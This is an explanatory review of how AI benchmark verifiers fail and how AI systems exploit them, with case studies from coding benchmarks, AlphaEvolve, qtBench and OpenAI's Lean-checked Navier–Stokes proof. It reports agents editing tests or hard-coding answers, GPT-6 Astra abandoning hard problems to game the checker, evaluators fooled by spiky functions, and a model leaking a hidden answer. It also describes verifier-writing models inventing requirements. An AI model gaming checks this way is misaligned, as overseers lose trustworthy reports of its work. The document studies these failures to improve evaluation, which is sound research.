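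For AppWorld, Abrich added a check that the number of new requests equals the number of coworkers who still owe money, and a similar check for a task that required adding songs to a play queue. The new checks rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed the 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. One of those 13 had started playing music unprompted, and neither version of the tests detected this.

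Comparing the whole end state could have caught the music. The verifier would record all the stored data before and after the run, then compare every change with those in a correct run. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, because even two correct runs will store different times and identification numbers, and requiring an exact match would reject correct runs. Abrich ignores such fields when he compares runs.

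### Running known answers through the verifier

These studies test the verifier by giving it solutions whose quality is known. Zhang and colleagues made this systematic. For each task, they assemble a reference solution that must pass and an empty attempt that must fail. They add near misses, such as the reference with one step removed, which should fail, and where they can, equivalents, which differ harmlessly from the reference and should pass. On some benchmarks, they also delete one check from the verifier and confirm that the verdict on at least one candidate changes. If no verdict changes, the candidates do not test that check.

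An audit of six coding benchmarks found faults in all of them. The auditors counted a verifier as faulty only when it gave the wrong verdict on a candidate solution they had run.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Varied computing work | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | Customer service for an airline and a bank | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and 24 more cannot tell a correct run from an empty one by its effect on the database |
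| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | Use of software tools, scored by a language model | 500 | 72 get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at the command line | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

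Some accepted errors were large. One task in Agents' Last Exam is to write a program that reorganises customers' transactions. Its verifier compares five totals, so a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another verifier passed a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

Checking the suspected faults made the list much shorter and more reliable. For Agents' Last Exam, a language model read the verifiers' code and reported 723 possible faults. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 remained. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36. Two reports proved false, one counterexample failed to run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks on the researchers' computers.

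A damaged reference solution can still be correct. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 results that the researchers had cut short or altered. The researchers checked those 44 by hand and found that 34 met every requirement of the task, often because the cut had removed something with no effect. Some of the 36 DeepSWE tasks in the table may also be sound, because Zhang and colleagues treat every patch with a missing block as incomplete, even though the block may be redundant.

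Running the reference solution cannot reveal that a test is too narrow. The developers' patch for pyreverse passes because it contains a function with the required name. Finding the fault requires a correct solution that differs from the reference, and the more it differs the better. The equivalent solutions for τ²-bench add only small steps, such as an extra lookup, and the official verifier accepted all of them. This is little evidence of how it would treat a correct solution that used a completely different approach.

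### Comparing independent solutions

Several AI systems working separately can produce correct solutions that differ from the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents revive scientific software that no longer runs, or write engineering programs from a specification. While building and auditing it, the team recorded 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. The team had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

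In one case, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference, which had applied a scale factor the specification never defined. In another, three models wrote identical logs for an industrial controller, each one step earlier than the reference log. The reference program contradicted a worked example in its specification. The researchers missed this because they had checked the verifier against outputs from the same program, which naturally agreed.

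Agreement between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove them right, since models can share a mistake. In one task involving a polygon whose edges crossed, four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the reference had repaired the outline before measuring it, while the program that graded the answers had not.

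Liu and colleagues also checked whether their pass marks were attainable. They solved each case by the method the specification prescribed and measured the error. Four tolerances were stricter than that method could meet, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed.

One of the two false acceptances involved a simulator of fluid flow. A proper simulator divides space into a grid and calculates how the fluid moves between cells. The researchers found that a 134-line program with no grid could earn full marks. It copied formulas from the specification and reported zero error in conserving fluid, and the verifier accepted this figure without checking it. Recomputing such figures from the program's output would fix the problem. The three strongest models had written real simulators, but no one could tell that from their scores.

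The ratio of 24 to 2 probably understates false acceptance, because these 28 defects are not a random sample. Researchers investigate when a strong model fails a task, but they have no similar reason to investigate when it passes. Zhang and colleagues, who planted wrong solutions, found that official verifiers erred mainly by being too lenient.

### Why a stricter test can reject good work

PatchDiff shows how accepting fewer wrong fixes can mean rejecting more correct ones. Of every 1,000 passing patches, it would find about 296 that behave differently from the developers' fix. If the hand-checked sample is typical, about 85 of those are certainly wrong. A benchmark that rejected every patch with a difference would remove those 85, but also about 211 others, many of which may be correct.

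Verifiers that AI agents write for themselves show the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write verifiers without access to the reference solutions. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers from their system, also called Veritas, rejected 89 per cent of the cut or altered results that the official tests also reject, but they accepted the reference solution on only 15 of 33 tasks. On τ²-bench, the researchers removed a set of instructions that told the model to check outcomes and keep each check as loose as possible. The model then wrote more checks, and its verifiers rejected more correct runs. Agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

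Some of these rejections came from requirements that the model had invented. In one airline task, a customer with silver status asked to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gave her one free bag, but the model wrote the verifier without access to that policy. The verifier treated her cheap ticket as including no free bags and rejected the correct booking. When the researchers gave the model a library of airline rules along with their instructions, its verifier accepted the booking.

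DeepSWE shows the opposite risk, that a benchmark accepts wrong fixes. Its designers wrote the checks by hand to accept any program with the requested functions, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official verifiers in the audit. But in about a third of the tasks, the checks accepted a patch with a block of code missing.

A test can be made stricter without rejecting correct solutions. Abrich's count of payment requests did this in a small trial, where it rejected no correct run. The task implies one request for each coworker who owes money, so every correct solution passes the check. By contrast, the name `get_annotation` came from one solution. Before adding a check, a test author can ask whether the requirement follows from the task or only from the reference solution. If the task description is too vague to tell, it needs to be fixed first.

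### Letting a model report a faulty test

An agent that works on a task for hours may discover that the task's test is wrong before any auditor does. In most benchmarks, reporting the error doesn't affect the agent's score. The agent can submit a correct solution and fail, or find a way to make the faulty test pass.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models a channel for reporting defects. She selected nine hard programming problems with known faults, such as a checker that rejects valid solutions or incorrect test data. The models could see and edit some of the test files. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the model wrote a fixed answer into its program or altered the tests, even when its solution was correct.

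Each condition had 360 runs, with each model attempting each problem five times. Without any intervention, 23.6 per cent of runs involved reward hacking. When agents had a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority, the share fell to 15.0 per cent. A written policy that prohibited editing tests and fixing answers reduced it to 9.7 per cent, and combining the policy with the tool reduced it to 5.3 per cent. A one-sentence instruction in the prompt reduced it only to 16.9 per cent.

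With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking entirely, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. Instead of just reporting a fault and giving up, the agents solved 52.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 50.6 per cent at the start, according to separate checks that did not rely on the faulty tests.

The reports also helped to find faulty problems, as 99.4 per cent of the reports described a real fault. A language model can also search the agent's reasoning and code comments for signs of concern, and 85.8 per cent of the concerns it found matched a real fault. When the reports were added to this monitoring, the share of runs in which a fault was found rose by about ten percentage points.

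But Gomez offered the reporting tool only on problems with faulty tests. She also ran nine problems with sound tests, though without the tool, so the experiment does not show how often a model would blame a sound test for its own failure. That rate matters a great deal when most tests are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests are faulty, and agents report half of the faulty ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones. The maintainers would receive 50 correct reports and 45 mistaken ones, and would have to check each report by running the test on a solution they already know is right.

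## Mathematical constructions with no formal criterion of success

Mathematicians can often state a goal exactly, whereas a bug report usually leaves out much of what a good fix must do. Sometimes they want an object with certain properties, such as an arrangement of spheres, and a computer can check whether a proposed object has them. Other times they want a rule that explains a pattern, but they have no agreed definition of an explanation. On both kinds of problem, AI systems have produced answers that scored well without solving the problem.

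### How AlphaEvolve searches for constructions

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, much as Sakana's system evolved GPU kernels. A language model rewrites the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores each new version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

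In most of these experiments, each evolved program was itself a search method, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. A single call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates, any of which might score well because of a gap in the evaluator.

Many of the results are still easy to check. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. Checking it for overlaps means comparing about 175,000 pairs. Rounding can leave tiny overlaps in a calculated arrangement, so Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements with a total overlap below about 10^-20, which is small enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlaps exists.

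### Impossibly good scores

The first problem that the team tried concerns the overlap between a function f and shifted copies of itself. It asks for the smallest constant C such that every f satisfies

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx ≤ C · (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had proved that C lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve looked for a function that would raise the lower bound. It could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and scored impossibly well.

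In a simplified example, an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve with a very thin spike at each of those points, and zero everywhere else, has almost no area, but the evaluator calculates its area as if it were tall throughout. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over each of a fixed set of equal intervals, because a computer can calculate their integrals without sampling. They did not repeat the experiment, but the same restriction led to improved bounds on several related problems.

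In another experiment, every network AlphaEvolve proposed was valid, but the evaluator filled the gaps between them incorrectly. The problem asks how few triangles a large network can contain when it has a given share of its possible connections. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one's share of possible triangles against its share of possible connections, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better, and AlphaEvolve's was below the proven minimum.

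The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below the curve. For example, a network with half of all possible connections need not contain any triangles, and one with two-thirds of them must contain at least 22.2 per cent of all possible triangles. Halfway between these two points, the straight line gives 11.1 per cent, but the true minimum is about 11.9 per cent. AlphaEvolve had spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

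The team repaired the evaluator with a known inequality. If m(ρ) is the minimum share of triangles when a share ρ of the connections is present, then for any larger share ρ′,

m(ρ) ≤ m(ρ′) ≤ m(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ).

The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each plotted point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. With only the two networks in the example, the new boundary is at 22.2 per cent at the halfway point. That is much too high, but the boundary can never fall below the true curve, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by finding better networks. It then converged on the correct curve.

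The team could recognise both exploits because a theorem limited the possible score, much as a chip's physical speed limits how fast a GPU kernel can run. On an open problem, a slightly inflated score might pass for a discovery. To guard against this, Georgiev and colleagues checked one problem with both a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. When they searched for seven cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie within a limited region, because rounding errors could otherwise let nearly parallel cylinders pass as a solution.

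Exact arithmetic cannot help when part of the test is a language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that identified a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the answer. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but when asked whether the function was periodic, it could begin its reply by naming it. The best programs got the model to name the function as quickly as possible. The team then restricted the replies to yes or no, which worked better, but the model often answered incorrectly.

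### Accurate scores that misled, and one that exposed a human mistake

A score can be accurate without measuring what people want to know. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and column of an n × n grid. The team using AlphaEvolve asked it for a program that worked for every n, but scored the program only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for all of those, including the 2,112 tiles needed when n is 2,025. One such program performed inconsistently when the team ran it on other values of n.

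Another problem asks for a set of N numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. In tests with sets of about 30,000 numbers, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the benchmark of N^1.5. The team analysed the construction and concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear for much larger ones. The result was therefore not evidence of a better general bound.

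In a third case, the surprising result was right. The team believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for every polynomial whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it ruled out fewer than they expected. The search might have been too weak, but the polynomials it found pointed to an oversight. Part of the team's boundary relied on nonzero real roots that are all the same size, and an odd number of such roots cannot sum to zero. The team proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

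The team could not tell a weak search from a human mistake by the score alone, so they had to understand why the polynomials worked. But Kulkarni (2026) notes in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* that people can sometimes certify the output of a system like AlphaEvolve without a readable explanation of why it works. In the benchmark qtBench, the whole task is to find such an explanation.

### Rules that explain a polynomial

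*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a set of 29 open problems and one solved problem for calibration. The problems come from algebraic combinatorics, which connects algebra with counting. Typically, an algebraic definition produces a polynomial for each whole number n. For small n, the coefficients are non-negative whole numbers, which suggests that they count something. The task is to find out what they count.

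The researchers explain this with Dyck paths. For n = 3, a Dyck path takes three steps north (N) and three steps east (E) on a grid, from one corner of a 3 × 3 square to the opposite one, without ever going below the diagonal. There are five such paths. The corresponding polynomial is

F(q) = 1 + 2q + q² + q³,

and its coefficients also add up to five. A solution is a rule that gives each path a number, so that one path gets 0, two get 1, one gets 2 and one gets 3. One such rule is the area, the number of whole grid squares between the path and the diagonal. But someone could also deal the same five values to the paths at random.

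| Path | Area | Values dealt at random |
|---|---|---|
| NENENE | 0 | 1 |
| NNEENE | 1 | 0 |
| NENNEE | 1 | 3 |
| NNENEE | 2 | 1 |
| NNNEEE | 3 | 2 |

Both columns reproduce F(q) exactly. There are 60 ways to assign the values, all giving the same polynomial, so the polynomial alone is no reason to prefer area. But at n = 4, where there are 14 paths, the area rule applies unchanged and produces the next polynomial. Assigning values at random requires already knowing that polynomial, because it determines how many paths get each value. Area therefore explains why the coefficients are nonnegative whole numbers, while the random assignment assumes that they are.

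More than one rule can be good. The mathematician James Haglund's bounce statistic follows a second path that bounces between the Dyck path and the diagonal. For the five paths in the table, from top to bottom, it gives 3, 1, 2, 1 and 0. These values also reproduce F(q), but without the definition they look as arbitrary as the random ones. A verifier that used area as its reference solution would reject them, even though bounce was a major breakthrough that took the field eight years to discover.

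### Why a proof would not settle the question

A proof can cover every value of n, while a test covers only finitely many, but even a rule with a correct proof can be useless. Suppose a program calculates the polynomial for any n from its algebraic definition and lists all the paths in alphabetical order. It then goes down the list, assigning 0 to a number of paths equal to the first coefficient, 1 to a number equal to the second, and so on. If mathematicians already know that the coefficients are never negative and add up to the number of paths, the program will reproduce the polynomial for every n. A proof assistant such as Lean could certify this, but nobody would have learned what the coefficients count.

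The same difficulty arises in nine of the problems, which ask for a bijection, a way of pairing objects so that each has exactly one partner. In an example from Cainelli and colleagues, the bijection must exchange the number of N steps at the start of a Dyck path with the number of E steps at the end. One solution reverses the path and swaps N and E, so NNEENE becomes NENNEE. This shows why as many paths start with a given number of N steps as end with that number of E steps.

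Another program lists all the paths with, say, two N steps at the start and one E step at the end, and then all the paths with one N step at the start and two E steps at the end. It pairs the two lists in order, first with first and second with second. This always works because the lists are equally long, but the equal length is what the pairing was supposed to explain. For n = 3 and n = 4, the two programs give the same answer for every path. They first differ at n = 5, where both answers still meet the stated requirement, so no test of that requirement could accept one program and reject the other.

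Cainelli and colleagues asked experts in the field what makes such a rule meaningful, and found no formal criterion. Mathematicians decide by reading the definition. A stricter mechanical test, such as a time limit, could catch some cheats. For n = 50, reversing a path takes almost no time, while a cheat that lists every path would have to list about 2 × 10^27 of them. But a more sophisticated cheat could calculate a path's position without writing out the list, and a natural rule might run too slowly to pass. Cainelli and colleagues warn that checks strict enough to reject every cheat could also exclude meaningful solutions.

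Other benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using different problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of problems that require hard discoveries but have answers that deterministic programs can check. This makes the scores easier to trust, but it excludes problems whose goal is an explanation.

### A checker, a model judge and an expert

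Each qtBench submission is a short Python program that first goes through five automatic checks. The checker stops at the first failure.

| Check | What the program must do |
|---|---|
| Permitted code | Use only a small set of Python functions, without importing other code or reading files |
| Size | Stay within limits that include 160 lines and 256 bytes of stored constants |
| Correct output | Reproduce the known polynomials, or pair the objects as required |
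| Consistency | Give each object the same result when the objects arrive in a different order or more than once |
| Resources | Stay within a memory limit and finish in 60 seconds for a rule or 480 for a bijection |

The size limit excludes programs that store long lists of answers. The consistency check catches a program that assigns values in the order in which the paths arrive. Neither test catches a short program that builds its own ordered list, like the one that pairs paths by position. The size limit could also reject a meaningful rule that needs more than 160 lines. The researchers accept this risk because they expect good rules to be short.

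A submission that passes the checker goes to a language model, which judges whether the rule is meaningful. The model receives the problem, the program and a list of known cheats, with an explanation of how each works. To build this list, the researchers had language models write programs that would pass the checker without solving the problem. The judging model can still reject a cheat that is not on the list. The researchers call an approved program a candidate solution, and an expert mathematician still has to review it.

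### What the models found

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two hours on each problem, and none of its submissions passed both the checker and the judge. In July 2026 they began working with OpenAI, whose unreleased models proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these genuine and say at least four involve some form of cheating. They are still assessing the other seven, including a proposed answer to a decades-old question about pairing Dyck paths by area and bounce.

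Seven of the 10 genuine solutions are constructions that passed both the checker and the judge. The researchers stress that their assessment is informal and does not certify that a construction is correct or new. One construction comes with a proof. For the others, the evidence the researchers describe is mainly that they match known polynomials over a limited range. Mathematicians in this field take a natural rule with that kind of support seriously as a conjecture.

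The other three are counterexamples. In each of these problems, the polynomials have a negative coefficient outside the range that the checker uses. One coefficient, for example, is −528. A set cannot have a negative number of members, so the rules that these problems ask for cannot exist. Before anyone knew this, a program could have matched every polynomial in the checker, looked natural to a judge and still been wrong.

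Expert review is slow partly because the AI-generated texts are poorly written and take a lot of work to understand. Eight of the proposed constructions came without code, so the checker could not run them. The researchers have classed two of the eight as cheating and have not yet accepted any.

### How far to trust the judge

To test the judge, Cainelli and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write two submissions for each of 51 simple problems about Dyck paths. One solved the problem properly, and the other hid a cheat but resembled the honest one in length and style. The researchers themselves confirmed which submissions were honest. Astra then judged each submission in a separate conversation, with the list of known cheats but no other tools. All 102 verdicts were correct, and each took less than 14 seconds.

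This shows that the judge can look beyond superficial similarity. But Astra both wrote the cases and judged them, so the test probably left out any type of cheat unfamiliar to the model. The researchers also acknowledge that the problems were synthetic and the programs not especially complex. A fairer test would use cheats written by other models and by mathematicians, including types not on the list.

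Even without that problem, 51 cheats are a small sample. By the rule of three, a judge that catches all of them could still miss up to about 6 per cent of similar ones. Kulkarni, whose system uses several language models to review proofs, also found that such reviewers improve the work but do not guarantee that it is correct.

The 51 honest submissions provide even less evidence about unexpected solutions, because Astra wrote them for simple problems and they probably followed familiar patterns. The judge might mistake a natural rule for an arbitrary one if it is as unfamiliar as bounce once was. The results on the open problems can't show whether this happens, because the researchers count a construction as genuine only if the judge has approved it. They could measure how often the judge wrongly rejects natural rules by testing it on ones that mathematicians discovered after the model's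 training ended.

### Whether the models know that they are cheating

Cainelli and colleagues report that cheating was common in the GPT-6 Astra runs. They conclude that the models cheat because they are not well aligned, meaning that they do not reliably pursue what their users intend. They argue that the models had enough information to avoid cheating, since the instructions explained what counts as cheating, and that they understood it, since frontier models reliably recognise cheating when they act as judges.

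The strongest evidence for this comes from Astra's written reasoning. The researchers say that the model frequently decided a problem was too hard, stopped working on it and tried to game the checker, though they do not report exactly how often. A model that does this is not simply mistaking an arbitrary rule for a natural one.

The judge's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the judge was looking for cheats in short programs for simple problems and had a list of known cheats to consult. An agent that has spent two hours on an open problem may not examine its own program the same way. The test also involved only Astra, and the researchers do not describe the reasoning of OpenAI's internal models. Some of the four proposals they class as cheating could be honest mistakes, since mathematicians also sometimes assume what they are trying to explain.

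Researchers could test this more directly by returning each rejected program to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asking whether it solves the problem. If the model usually said no, a lack of understanding would be a poor explanation for the cheating. The design of the task might still contribute. In Gomez's experiment, agents cheated less when they could report a faulty test. Researchers could run qtBench with and without an explicit option to submit no solution, and compare how often the models cheat.

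## OpenAI's 2026 proofs and what Lean verification settles

Many mathematical questions ask only whether a statement is true, and a proof can settle those, though it cannot show that a qtBench rule explains anything. In September and October 2026, OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of such statements, including one that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. An unreleased model produced the proofs, and many came with a second version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

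### How Lean checks a proof

For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m. The proof has to supply a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m and justify that choice. The number k + m works because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. The kernel would reject a proof that used k × m instead.

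Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. A large search can find gaps in a test suite, but a sound kernel never accepts a wrong proof, no matter how many proofs an AI system tries.

Writing formal proofs used to take far too long for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems can now do much of it through autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean.

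### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel is a program, and a bug could cause it to accept a false proof. The risk is small, because the kernel is short and programmers have written independent checkers for Lean proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes three other gaps.

Lean accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, relies on three standard ones. An author who adds another assumes something instead of proving it, and if the new axiom contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of any statement. A reader can easily catch an added axiom, because a single command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on.

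Authors can also take shortcuts in Lean. They can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and everything built on that step then passes too. They can also use commands that hand part of the checking to the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, so readers have to trust the compiler as well.

No command can check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Suppose an author mistypes the definition of an even number as n = 3k. The proof above still works with 3 in place of 2, and Lean accepts it, but the theorem is now about multiples of three, even though its name still mentions even numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls comparing the statement with the intended question the crucial check that humans still have to make. This usually takes far less work than checking the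 proof, because people only need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law. Its left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as the flow carries it along, and its right side is the sum of the forces on that piece. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

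Friction tends to smooth out motion, but the term (u · ∇)u allows a flow to intensify itself. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call blowup. A real fluid can't do that, so blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

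Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official problem, which can be settled by proving any one of four statements. Statements A and B claim that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Statements C and D claim that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown. A and C would both be true if a fluid could break down only with the help of a force, so proving C would not disprove A.

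On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of statements C and D. For any viscosity, the proof constructs a smooth force that acts on a fluid initially at rest and makes its maximum speed grow without bound as time approaches 1. The fluid's total energy stays finite.

C requires that no smooth solution with finite energy lasts for all time. Besides showing that one flow blows up, the manuscript therefore has to rule out a second flow under the same force that stays smooth, with finite energy, for all time. A formal statement that omitted this second requirement would be easier to prove but would not settle the official problem.

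### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents. They also set some easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups.

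The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI does not plan to claim the prize.

The approach was fairly familiar, despite the scale of the search. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing forces that cause blowup, and by 2023 they had succeeded for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining difficulty was to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used the same approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after hearing of their progress, which OpenAI denies, as Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims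 blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

### Choosing the flow before the force

The construction starts with a flow, then works out the force. This works for any smooth flow, because a mathematician can put any u and p into the equation and define f as whatever is left over. But when the flow's speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too.

A simpler equation shows how to avoid this. If a body's speed v satisfies dv/dt = f, then v = 1/(1 − t) requires a force of 1/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite at t = 1. If the speed instead satisfies dv/dt = v² + f, the same motion requires no force, because the v² term supplies the acceleration. The Navier–Stokes equations also multiply velocity by velocity, in the term (u · ∇)u, but pressure and friction make it much harder for that term to supply the acceleration needed.

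OpenAI's flow is a vortex with a core that shrinks as it speeds up. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, set out its proportions. The core's radius shrinks like (1 − t)^(1/2) and its length like (1 − t)^(1/2 − h), while its speed grows like (1 − t)^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive constant below 1/100. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core's energy changes like

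(1 − t) · (1 − t)^(1/2 − h) · (1 − t)^(−1 − 2h) = (1 − t)^(1/2 − 3h).

The exponent is positive, so the core's energy falls towards zero even as its speed grows without limit.

This vortex alone would still need a force that becomes infinite. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) builds the vortex and calculates the remainder. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) cancels the troublesome part of that remainder by adding rapid ripples to the flow. A ripple averages to zero over a full cycle, but its square does not, so the ripples have a lasting effect on the larger flow through (u · ∇)u. Repeated corrections then leave a smooth force.

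Lei and Ren claim no original contribution. They aim to give a readable account of OpenAI's argument, which they call a major advance. OpenAI's manuscript has 166 pages, and Lei and Ren's account of its first part alone has about 180.

### The objection to the outside force

Most specialists had hoped to learn whether a fluid can blow up without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) that the official problem is now solved but this more important question is not. Córdoba defended using a force, arguing that all known fluids are subject to one. But OpenAI's force has a very particular form that nobody would expect to find in nature.

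OpenAI's researchers explicitly assigned the model statements C and D, and the official text has allowed a force since 2000. Howlett nevertheless describes the force as a loophole that the model exploited, which makes it sound like reward hacking. Fefferman, who wrote the official text, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled. The proof meets the specification, but specialists are disappointed because the specification did not cover what they most wanted to know.

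Ten days after the announcement, Constantin and colleagues posted a proof that limits how far the construction can be extended. It concerns analytic forces, which meet a stricter condition than smoothness. A smooth function can be zero throughout one region and rise gently outside it, but an analytic function that is zero throughout any small region must be zero everywhere. Zero force and a uniform pull like gravity are both analytic, while OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic.

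Constantin and colleagues consider flows that, like OpenAI's, have a core that is perfectly symmetrical about an axis and obey the same limits on how fast the vortex can shrink and speed up. If the force is analytic and stays suitably bounded, the velocity is analytic in space at each moment before the supposed blowup. The difference between the flow and a rotated copy of itself is then analytic as well. Because this difference is zero in the core, it must be zero throughout the surrounding region, so the flow there is symmetrical too. A second theorem in the paper shows that a symmetrical flow within those limits cannot blow up.

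So nobody can remove the force from OpenAI's construction and keep both features. The theorem does not cover flows whose cores are only nearly symmetrical, and Constantin and colleagues say they do not know how to replace exact symmetry with a close approximation. Howlett therefore overstated the result by reporting it as proof that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the full problem. Whether a fluid can blow up without a force remains open.

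### A wrong proof translated into a correct one

OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to treat the Lean proof as a check of the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues begin with a deliberately faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and argues that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

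The claim was true and the new Lean proof was valid, but that did not confirm the original argument. A system that keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it can remove an error from the original argument, or replace a correct argument with one that is easier to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, and it bounds the size of the function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. In the written proof, bounding the first m derivatives of that second function requires a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma it supposedly verifies.

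The written version nevertheless looks right. F is a sum of waves, and if its first m + 4 derivatives are bounded, a wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). By an earlier bound in the manuscript, recovering a function from its rate of change can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. The number of waves with frequencies near a given size grows in proportion to that size, so together they contribute about 1/|k|², and these contributions have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a version with 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative. Since F has derivatives of every order, the final theorem can use either bound.

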